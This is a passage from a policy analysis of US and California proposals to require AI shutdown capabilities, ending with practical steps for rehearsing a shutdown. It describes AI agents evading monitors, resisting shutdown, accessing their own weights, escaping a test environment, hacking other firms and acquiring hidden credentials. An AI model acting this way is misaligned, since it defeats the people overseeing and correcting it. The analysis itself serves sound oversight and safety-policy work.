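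This gap matters less than it would for a model in public use, because a model that is only learning to predict text does not act in the world. It still matters if the company discovers that someone has tampered with the training run, or if its tests of a checkpoint reveal a dangerous ability. Adding "or training" to the first item would close the gap.

The Secretary must also consider requiring a graduated set of measures, matched to how severe and immediate a risk is:

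- slowing the model's output, or limiting its users or computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version

If a model started misusing its access to the web, the developer could switch off browsing while a hospital kept using the same model to summarise records. Such options would make managers more willing to act early, since a wrong decision would do less harm.

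But the department only has to consider these measures. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a duty to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. In the bill's text, throttling appears only among the measures to consider. If the Secretary left them out, companies could comply with few options between suspending individual accounts and stopping the model for everyone, which is close to the choice Lieu criticised in June.

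### Incident reports and voluntary standards

Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. One kind is unintended conduct by a system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The other kinds, which require no harm, include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a system's concealment of its actions from a monitor, and a loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An example of loss of control would be a system gaining access to its own weights without permission.

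CISA would therefore receive reports of many near misses that California's SB 53 leaves out, but not necessarily of a failed shutdown mechanism. If a shutdown command failed because the engineer's permissions had expired, the company would have no incident to report, because nobody had interfered with the command and the model had neither hidden anything nor pursued a goal of its own.

CISA would also have 180 days from enactment to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a model. These could include a timetable for tests and a form for recording the results. The standards might appear three months after the first binding rules, after engineers had already built their systems. CISA could make the useful parts binding in the next year's rules, if it has the authority.

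### Emergency orders and penalties

The bill would let the Secretary order a company to act after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". The order must be proportionate to the incident and can require any of the four listed actions. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration but must obey in the meantime. If the department does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The Secretary must report to Congress on what happened.

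The bill provides more due process than Anthropic had in June, but it might not have let officials act then at all, because weak safeguards are not a covered incident. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports the bill, said in the sponsors' announcement that it would empower the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, however, a credible risk can trigger only the graduated measures that the department may write into its rules, while an emergency order requires a covered incident.

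A company that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violated the emergency provisions. In setting the amount, the Secretary must consider whether the company acted in good faith and whether it disclosed the violation voluntarily. A year of penalties at the lower maximum would total $730 million, so a company that knew its switch was broken would have a strong reason to repair it.

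### How the department would find a broken switch

The penalty for a faulty switch has little effect if nobody knows about the fault. The bill's only audit comes after an emergency order, when CISA could inspect the site or examine the system's records. To learn of a fault earlier, the department would have to use powers that Congress designed for other purposes.

CISA could try to require tests through its yearly rules. It could argue that a company "maintains" a capability only if the capability works, and that the company cannot know this without testing it. Most people would understand the word that way when talking about a fire alarm. A company that opposed the rule could reply that the bill lists what the rules must require, and that testing is not on the list. It could add that Congress provided for audits and on-site inspections after an order but left them out of the ordinary duties,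 presumably on purpose. CISA could well lose this argument, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision means judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

The department's investigative powers are legally safer. The bill lets it subpoena documents and take testimony under oath without waiting for an incident. At little expense, an official could ask each company whether it has ever stopped a model that customers were using and, if so, when it last did, how long that took, and what kept running afterwards.

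A subpoena can only obtain existing records and testimony about what people already know. It would not require the company to test its shutdown switch, and an executive might honestly testify that the switch works when it does not. If the Secretary believed a violation was about to occur, the department could refer the case to the Attorney General, who might persuade a court to order a demonstration, but this would be a slow way to check the software.

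The bill would make voluntary cooperation easier because it exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws. A developer could tell CISA about an embarrassing failure in a drill without journalists obtaining the report through a records request. However, other developers would not learn of the failure either, and they may have the same problem. CISA could publish the lessons without naming the company, though the bill does not require it to.

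Congress could more simply add a fifth duty, to demonstrate each year that the other four capabilities work. The drafters already expect CISA to revise the rules annually and to be able to verify a shutdown on site. They would only have to let it verify shutdowns before an emergency as well as after one.

### The exclusion for testing

An event counts as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is sensible because testers deliberately provoke models into deceiving people or resisting shutdown. If every successful attempt counted as an incident, companies would have to file many reports about tests that went as planned, and some might run fewer tests.

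The exclusion may also cover the Hugging Face incident, which began during an internal test. OpenAI could have argued that the whole incident was structured testing, in which case it would have owed the department no report and the Secretary could not have issued an order. The opposing argument is that the models' conduct stopped being part of a test once they reached another company's systems. The bill partly supports this view by defining red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment". But it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still argue that the exclusion applied.

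The second reading seems better, because the exclusion makes sense only for tests that remain contained. But a company would have strong reason to argue for the first, perhaps while officials were deciding whether to order a shutdown. The yearly rules could not easily resolve this, because the Secretary may update the definitions of covered companies and technology but has no such instruction for covered incidents. Congress could limit the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

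The same words would apply to shutdown exercises. If a model tried to evade shutdown during a rehearsal, the company would not have to tell the government, even though that might be the most important finding an exercise could produce. Exempting exercises from penalties encourages companies to make them realistic. Congress could keep that exemption and still require a confidential report whenever a model resisted shutdown.

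### Thirty days to repair a defect

Under another clause, a minor violation, or a "technical defect" that leads to a violation, does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This helps a developer that wants to test its switch, because if its engineers stop a service and find that two clusters kept running, they can fix the problem within that time without fear of a fine.

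The clause does much less to persuade a reluctant company to test its switch. A company that never tests won't discover a defect, so the 30 days never begin. A developer whose switch had been broken for two years could be in the same legal position as one that tested every month and repaired each fault promptly. A fault that took three months to fix would become a violation once the company had known about it for 30 days, so managers who suspected a deep problem would have an incentive not to look for it. The credit for good faith and voluntary disclosure would reduce that incentive but not remove it.

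The clause, read literally, also covers emergency orders. Suppose a company received an order to stop a model, found that its switch did not work, and repaired it 29 days later. At $20 million a day, the penalty could reach $580 million, but the company could claim that no violation had occurred. A court might reject this claim on the grounds that "technical defect" appears next to "de minimis violation" and so refers only to trivial faults. The drafters could avoid the question by excluding emergency orders from the clause. They could also reserve the 30 days for companies that find a defect in a scheduled test, which would make the weak incentive to test fairly strong.

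### Support, objections and prospects

Several groups concerned with AI risk support the bill, including ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argued in the sponsors' announcement that companies able to shut down their agents will ship faster and win customers in riskier markets. Customers would presumably want evidence that the shutdown works, but the bill does not require anyone to produce it.

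The announcement also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a "guaranteed shutdown capability". The poll is good evidence that the idea is popular, but weaker evidence of support for the bill as written, because a capability that has not been tested is not guaranteed to work.

Lieu expected critics to object that the government already has the tools it needs, and the June directive is a reasonable answer to that objection. Connor Leahy of ControlAI endorsed the bill but said that more work was needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. A shutdown power is useful only if people can still use it when they need to.

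The breadth of the emergency power is a more serious worry. AI models often do things their developers did not intend, and many of these could count as a loss of control under the bill's definition. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company might find a covered incident somewhere in its logs. The order would have to be proportionate and a court could review it, but the model might be off for weeks before the court ruled. Regular exercises would not prevent such abuse, but they would at least give both sides a record of the losses a shutdown causes.

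In August, Lieu said he wanted the bill passed before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives lists it as H.R. 9917, and it is still a proposal. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors would probably have to reintroduce it, which would be a convenient time to add a testing requirement.

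### The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

By December, attention had moved to broader bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious ones, which do not include the Kill Switch Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have outsiders evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. This trigger seems to allow action before an incident, so it would suit a case like Anthropic's better than the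 Kill Switch Act does. Maloy said the bill would also add "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work. The announcement does not mention shutdown tests or exercises, but press releases do not usually go into that much detail.

The sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". A regulator with these powers could make a successful shutdown one of its standards and have an on-site evaluator observe it.

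The Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. Until then, the government could order a company to stop a model without having checked that the company could do it, which is also the main weakness of the Kill Switch Act. Congress could require a simple shutdown demonstration earlier, since that takes much less preparation than a full set of safety standards.

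Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, with Democrat Lori Trahan as co-leader. The bill went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In the July version, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the law applied to anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification. It would therefore have covered a developer during training, before it had a product to sell.

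*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on containing models to the bill because of the Hugging Face incident. Containment is meant to keep a model inside its test environment, and a shutdown is for when containment has failed. A bill that addressed only containment would leave a company unprepared for what OpenAI's staff faced in July.

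Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent verification organizations, outside bodies that would assess the developers. Without a binding standard, each organization might decide for itself whether to ask for a shutdown test, and a developer might prefer to hire one that did not. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

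The third bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, also relies on independent verification organizations but would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. A licensing authority could refuse approval until it had seen the model shut down. That would give companies a strong incentive to build a working shutdown switch, but a licence granted at release would not show that the switch still worked a year later.

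| Bill | Power to stop or block a model | Who would check the company | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security orders, after a covered incident | CISA, after an order | Introduced in July |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce can block a release or order an emergency halt | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, updated | Government can block dangerous models | Independent verification organizations | Summary published in November |
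| MONITOR Act | No release without approval | Independent verification organizations | New Senate bill |

Developers may have outside auditors before Congress passes any of these bills. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. These auditors could ask to see a shutdown even if no law required one. The three broader bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so California could still require an independently verified kill switch.

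## California's 2026 plan for an independently verified kill switch

On 18 September 2026, two years after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which returned to the question of whether developers can stop their models. Kuang (2026) pointed out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the vetoed bill. Newsom cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, as well as AI agents that had defeated their makers' security and hacked other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed.

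### What the order asked for

In the order, Newsom told the state's Government Operations Agency to advise him by 16 November on possible changes to California's AI safety laws. One was to require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with its efficacy "verified on an ongoing basis by an independent verification organization". Such an organization is an auditor that the state has designated as expert enough to assess AI models for safety risks.

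That wording goes well beyond SB 1047, which would have had an auditor check once a year whether a developer had complied. A developer could arguably have complied by having a shutdown capability it had never used. Verifying efficacy requires finding out whether the switch works, which is hard to do from documents. The word "ongoing" also rules out a single demonstration before release, although it could mean anything from an annual visit to continuous monitoring.

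California's plan comes closest of the American proposals to a witnessed rehearsal, but it would test the switch more than the staff. A verifier could send an automatic stop command to a small service every week and record that it worked, without the managers who would have to order a real shutdown ever taking part.

Newsom also asked for advice on placing verification organizations inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers for periodic audits. Wasil and colleagues had recommended resident auditors and emergency drills but had not connected the two. Under Newsom's list, the same kind of organization would do both jobs, so the person checking the switch could already work on site and know which systems the company runs.

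The order does not define a kill switch, so it is unclear whether the switch would have to stop training runs, internal deployment or copies at cloud partners. The requirement may cover more companies than the proposal for resident auditors, which applies only to "large frontier developers", those above SB 53's revenue threshold. The kill switch would apply to "frontier models" in general, so a smaller company with an equally powerful model might need one too. This makes sense because lower revenue does not make a company's model safer, but a small company would find continuous verification harder to afford.

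None of this was binding on developers. The order only asked experts to consider a shutoff, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Newsom announced the panel five days later in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), leaving the panel less than eight weeks to do its work. Its four members were Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They know technology policy well, but a shutdown test would also need advice from engineers who run large computing clusters.

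### Where the verifiers would come from

Newsom had signed two laws earlier in September that could supply the verifiers. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets up a system for designating independent verification organizations. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to the order, verification organizations review models for safety risks and "make recommendations" to address them, so an organization that found a broken switch could recommend a repair but might not be able to require it.

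The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, shows how legislators expected the two laws to fit together. At that point the bill provided for a minimum compliance standard, to help auditors judge whether a model met the law's requirements, and an advanced safety standard, to help them judge whether it went substantially beyond those requirements. The state would designate as verification organizations only those auditors with proven expertise in the more demanding assessments, whom the committee called "super-auditors".

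The July version of the bill assigned the work to a new commission in a different agency, but Newsom's order assigns it to the Government Operations Agency. Legislators evidently changed the arrangements before passing the bill and may have changed other details too.

The July text would have only partly suited a shutdown test. Advanced standards had to cover whether a developer's measures to "prevent, mitigate, and respond to" risks were adequate, and a kill switch is a way to respond. But the standards concerned models "in operation", so an assessor might have tested the public service and ignored a training run.

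If legislators make the switch compulsory, having one becomes a matter of minimum compliance, which an ordinary registered auditor could check. Newsom's order would reserve that job for verification organizations. That seems right, because finding every machine that runs a model takes more technical skill than reading a policy.

The July text also offered a way to try shutdown tests without another law. Independent experts could submit advanced standards to the commission, which could run voluntary pilot programmes to see how well its standards worked. If the signed law kept these provisions, a safety group could propose a yearly live shutdown as a standard for developers to try. Developers could refuse, because under the bill nobody could be liable solely for failing to meet a standard.

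Newsom's order requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027. By 1 December 2027 the agency must finish a second set of preparations, apparently for the auditor register, and begin the work that follows. Auditors can hardly apply until the agency publishes its criteria, so California is unlikely to have a designated verification organization before the middle of 2027.

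Neither law seems to require a developer to hire an independent auditor. In July the committee observed that California had never required independent audits of AI, and SB 813 as it then stood would not have done so. The signed version probably doesn't either, since Newsom asked in September whether developers should face such a requirement.

### What California can check today

Until those organizations exist, California depends largely on what developers choose to disclose or must report under SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a multi-author study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how the state should carry out that law. SB 53 relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies are supposed to verify their claims.

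California has made more progress on collecting developers' reports than on verifying them. According to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, developers can use a confidential portal to report critical safety incidents and submit periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Members of the public can also use the portal, so an employee or customer can contradict a company's account. But the summaries still give officials no direct evidence that a company could stop its model.

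SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would not normally cover a failed shutdown test, so the state would learn about the failure only if the company or an employee chose to report it.

Ziosi and the other writers conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list early choices for the state, including how detailed companies' published safety frameworks should be. The level of detail matters for shutdown because one framework might mention only that the company has an incident response plan, while another might give the time needed to stop a model everywhere and the date of the last successful test.

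SB 53's penalties could already apply to such a false claim, but someone would first have to discover that it was false. A regulator could discover that much more easily from a verifier's timed record of the test than from a company's description of it.

The study also describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy, in which officials who act too early may lock in bad rules and those who wait may leave the public exposed. A shutdown test avoids most of this dilemma because it measures something that exists now.

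People who worked on the study have since joined both the state and the developers, the two sides of the system it describes. Michael Chen is now at the Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the study, is at OpenAI. The study discloses these moves and says they had already finished their work on it. California will recruit verifiers from the same small field that the developers hire from.

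### What the November report recommends

The Government Operations Agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 18 November and covers much more than shutdown. In its summary, the Governor of California highlights state baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. The testing and verification would cover training runs, which the July text of SB 813 might have missed and the AI Kill Switch Act does not mention.

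The summary proposes that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for stopping their models. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost, adds that developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut down models in an emergency. A verifier therefore probably could not approve a shutdown procedure just by reading it, but it is less clear what would count as a demonstration.

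The required protocol covers the human part of a shutdown, such as who can order it and whom to call at a cloud company, and the required demonstration covers the technical part. If the state checked them separately, a company could pass both checks and still fail in an emergency. Its engineers might stop a model when a verifier asked them to, but no one would have tested whether the person named in the protocol would give the order.

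Saxena (2026), in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that the state would gain the power to order an immediate shutdown if a system threatened immediate harm and the company responsible was unable or unwilling to bring it under control. Officials could use this power before anyone was hurt, whereas an order under the AI Kill Switch Act would have to wait for an incident.

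An order with heavy penalties might persuade a company that is unwilling to contain its model, but it would achieve nothing if the company has already tried and failed. The state would then need someone else to cut off the machines, most obviously the cloud company that runs them. SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to be able to do this, but SB 53 dropped the duty, and the Governor's summary covers only developers.

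The trigger gives officials another reason to want tests in advance. Before using the power, they would have to judge whether the developer could contain the danger, perhaps within minutes and with little information beyond the company's assurances. A recent, independently verified shutdown would be good evidence that the developer could, while a failed test would be a reason to call cloud companies immediately.

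The agency also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Newsom had asked about widening the definition of these incidents to include losses of control like those developers had recently reported. With both changes, officials would learn of many more near misses while there was still time to help.

The shorter deadline would help less with incidents that a company is slow to detect. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and the 48-hour deadline presumably would too. Some of the agents Newsom mentioned in his order had been hacking other companies undetected for months, and a 48-hour deadline would not have revealed those cases any sooner. The first reports would also be incomplete, because a company that has just stopped a model may not yet know what happened. The state would need a later report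 to learn how long the shutdown took and whether the first attempt failed.

Another recommendation would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. According to *Newsom*, a campaign page by AI Special Session, the state would hold this power in reserve until automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. A developer would have to obey such a limit by restricting the AI agents that do research on its internal computers, where outsiders cannot see them. A shutdown demonstration that covered only the developer's publicly available service would therefore miss the systems the state might most want to stop.

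### How often, by what method and before whom

The order comes closer to answering these questions than the public accounts of the November report do. It specifies what kind of outsider would check the switch and says that the checking must be ongoing. The Governor's summary calls the protocols "verified" and third-party oversight in general "ongoing." CalMatters reports a duty to demonstrate a shutdown but doesn't say to whom.

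Neither account gives a testing interval, a time limit for stopping a model or a test method. Charlie Bullock of LawAI praised the report's detailed guidance on emergency shutdown authorities, but the power to order a shutdown doesn't set a schedule for testing one. If the 85-page report is more specific about testing, that detail has not yet come up in public debate.

These gaps could matter a good deal once legislators turn the recommendations into bills. A developer would satisfy a duty to "demonstrate the ability" to shut down by stopping one model once before the law's first deadline, no matter how much its systems changed afterwards. Legislators could keep the order's stronger wording, "on an ongoing basis", by attaching it to the demonstration.

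"Ongoing" still needs a minimum frequency, because a company and its verifier could otherwise choose one convenient for both. The law could set a minimum, such as one full test a year, and let the Government Operations Agency require more after major changes to a model or its infrastructure. The agency could also write the test method into the state's baseline standards and revise it as the technology changes.

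Newsom's September order proposed independent checks of companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, with each verification organization deciding which standards were adequate. Under the November plan, the state would set the baseline. This is an improvement for a kill switch, because one verifier could otherwise test it by watching a live service stop while another accepted a simulation.

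### Support and objections

In the best-documented response from a developer, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Cuéllar, told CalMatters that the company was encouraged to see the report advance the debate on issues such as independent evaluation. The statement welcomes part of the plan but does not commit Anthropic to a shutdown demonstration or to supporting a state power to order one.

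Anthropic's earlier statements suggest that it would accept fairly strict rules. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June for a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for several dangers, including loss of control, and a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if it was too unsafe. The company's accompanying proposal would give evaluators access to its most capable models and unredacted risk reports. None of the components that the committee quotes involves watching the company stop a model, though reversing a release in practice requires that ability.

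Several technology trade associations opposed SB 813 while it was before the Assembly, even though the verification framework it set up was voluntary. They will probably resist a bill that makes verification compulsory.

OpenAI has a particular reason to be wary of shutdown tests. In the week of the report, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company over cyberattacks by its agents. Lawyers defending such a case might advise against recording failed tests, because a plaintiff could use the records to argue that the company knew its controls were weak. A law could reduce this fear by restricting the use of test results in lawsuits, but the protection should apply only if the company promptly repairs the faults it finds. Otherwise, a company could ignore a known fault and escape responsibility.

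Safety groups praised the plan. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) collects their comments from the Governor's press releases, which featured supporters. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session of the Legislature or use the powers he already had. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project also called for immediate action. Most of these comments concern the plan as a whole, so they are weak evidence that anyone has examined the shutdown test closely.

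AI Special Session, a grassroots campaign, objects that the plan is too cautious. The agency did not recommend an immediate cap on automated AI research, but the campaign wants legislators to impose one now because the danger may become clear only when it is too late to act. The same reasoning applies to shutdown tests, which would burden a developer far less than a cap on its research.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a trade blog post, makes the more practical criticism that officials will have to judge under pressure what counts as an "emergency" in California's plan unless someone first defines the evidence they need. The post relies on summaries of the plan, so the full report may partly answer this criticism. Even so, the post sensibly advises companies to hold a tabletop exercise, then a live drill where feasible, and to keep the results, including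 the failures.

### What is law and what is still a proposal

California has enacted the means of recognising qualified verifiers, but not the duty to prove that a model can be stopped.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Effect on shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | Developers publish frameworks and report incidents; no shutdown test |
| SB 813 | Law; criteria for verification organizations due by 1 May 2027 | Creates a pool of possible verifiers |
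| AB 1405 | Law; preparations apparently due by 1 December 2027 | Creates a register of auditors |
| Kill switch verified on an ongoing basis | Option raised in the September order | Would test the switch repeatedly |
| Demonstrated shutdown and verified protocols | Recommended | Would require developers to show that they can stop a model |
| State shutdown order | Recommended | Would let officials intervene if a developer fails to |
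| Incident reports within 48 hours | Recommended; SB 53 still allows 15 days for most | Would alert officials sooner |

Newsom wants to close this gap before he leaves office in January. On 23 November he said his administration had drafted legislation that he wanted passed within 30 days. He could call a special session, but told the Sacramento Press Club, "I need a partner." Three days later, Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported that legislative leaders had not publicly committed to one.

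At an event described in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026), Newsom said that by 1 December four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, but he did not name them. Two senators have separately announced proposals. Josh Becker wants to control the pace of AI development, and McNerney wants to set safety standards and require safety evaluations. McNerney's proposal seems a better fit for a shutdown test, because an evaluator examining a model could also watch the company shut it down.

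The new Legislature is due to be sworn in on 7 December, when members can begin to introduce bills. Newsom plans to issue another executive order that week so that agencies can start administrative work before the bills pass. The order could direct officials to draft a test procedure and decide who would receive the results, which would save time if a law followed. It could not by itself give the state a new power to shut down private companies' models.

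The decision will probably fall to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra. Wolffe considers Becerra more likely than Newsom to call a special session, if he finds one necessary. Becerra has called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He has also said that companies do not get to grade their own safety. His promise covers the state's power to order a shutdown more clearly than a company's duty to rehearse one, so a bill could include every item on his list and still omit the demonstration.

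A law passed in a special session could take effect immediately, according to Wolffe, but California might have no designated verification organization for several months. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, after both of the order's deadlines, but that would leave another year in which nobody had to check developers' switches. Legislators could avoid this choice by requiring a first demonstration with a state official present soon after the law took effect, and having verification organizations oversee later ones once they exist.

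## What a rehearsed shutdown would require in practice

An official attending a developer's first shutdown demonstration would need to know what a complete shutdown looks like. There is no public account of a frontier developer rehearsing one. In June 2026, however, Anthropic had to withdraw its two newest models without warning, and the companies that resold them left a rough record of the withdrawal.

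### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June the company received an export control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic cut off every user because, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

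The public evidence on how long this took consists mostly of outage notices. Anthropic announced the suspension on Claude's status page about three and a half hours after the order, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon Web Services, which offers Anthropic's models to its customers, posted a notice after about four hours. According to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026) shows that the software company Notion announced after almost six hours that it had disabled Fable 5. The web host Netlify reported failing requests after eleven hours, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026).

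These are announcement times, and the models may have stopped answering much earlier. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that the main resellers lost Fable 5 all at once and that running sessions began to fail. The withdrawal could therefore have taken a few minutes or several hours. A planned exercise could measure how long a withdrawal takes by recording the time of the last output from every place where the model runs. The late notices from Notion and Netlify matter less for safety, because these companies presumably pass requests to copies that someone else runs.

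Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", all of whom lost access to it. The company's other models kept working. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot coding assistant but still offered three other Claude models. Most users did not regain access to Fable 5 until 1 July.

The episode suggests that a large developer can withdraw a popular model quickly, even from its cloud partners. It is much weaker evidence that the developer can shut the model down. Anthropic did not say in either statement whether it had stopped using the models itself. During the block, it trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and government researchers tested the new safeguards, so the model was probably still running somewhere.

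Anthropic also had to stop far more than the government had asked for, because it could not separate foreign users from American ones. Other orders may be just as selective; DW reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A company can obey an order only as precisely as its controls allow, so an exercise should include both a full stop and a partial order, such as one of the graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act.

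### From the alarm to the decision

In June the government made the decision, and Anthropic's managers only had to work out how to comply. If the company lost control of an AI, it might well be the first to notice, so a useful exercise would begin with an alarm. Suppose a monitor reports at 3 a.m. on a Sunday that one of the company's internal AI agents has copied a password from a machine it had no reason to access. Customers use the same model, and the company is training a newer version.

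The responder on duty has to find out whether the alarm is real, then pause the agent or wake someone who can order a stronger response. The plan should name one person who may order a full shutdown, and at least two deputies in case that person is unreachable. None of them should need the chief executive's approval, because a chief executive who wanted to keep the model running could withhold it.

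Organizers can make this stage harder by supplying conflicting evidence or by telling the first deputy not to answer the phone. They should time two intervals, one from the alarm to the order and one from the order to the last output. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for responding to alerts would limit the first interval for a pause, and a company could set a similar default for a full shutdown.

### Saving and stopping the training run

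A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, each holding part of the model or of the data needed to continue training it. To save a checkpoint, every machine must save its part from the same point in training. An engineer then ends the job on every machine, switches off the software that would restart it, and locks the checkpoint so that nobody resumes training from it by accident.

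Saving a checkpoint before shutting down a training run takes time, and the model keeps running until the engineer ends the job. That delay is usually acceptable if the model is only learning to predict text. In reinforcement learning, where the model may be using tools, the engineer should stop its output at once and accept the loss of any work since the last checkpoint. Staff should practise both kinds of shutdown, because an engineer who knows only the first might wait for a checkpoint while the model goes on acting.

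The team should also confirm that the saved checkpoint loads, since an incomplete one may be useless. It should keep a copy that nobody can alter, because investigators may need the model exactly as it was at the time of the alarm.

A sudden stop could also strain electrical equipment. Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026) reports that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis developed cracks, and that batteries there help smooth out swings in power. The article is about normal operation, but tens of thousands of chips stopping in the same second would also cause a large swing. Engineers should probably reduce the load in steps when the emergency allows it.

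### Ending the internal agents

An AI agent is a model working in a loop: it chooses an action, uses a tool to carry it out and reads the result. Once the company stops inference, the agent can't choose its next action, but programs it has already started may continue. It might have scheduled a script to run on Monday morning or rented a server from another company. Staff also have to find these and shut them down, and revoke the agent's passwords and access tokens.

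The company may not know about every credential the agent has. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that agents have already acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators. The safe course is therefore to replace every credential the agent could have reached, which is tedious and will lock out some human staff. An exercise would show how long that takes and which ordinary work it interrupts.

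Staff should stop inference before they cancel an agent's password, because an agent that is still running may switch to another account. They also have to work without the model's help, which engineers who normally ask it to diagnose a fault or write a command may find harder than they expect.

### Cutting off customers and cloud partners

To shut down the public service, engineers first block new requests at the gateway, the software that customers' requests pass through. They then end active sessions and any queued jobs, and finally stop the processes that hold the model in the chips' memory. Blocking requests is quick and easy to see, so an observer could mistake it for the whole shutdown.

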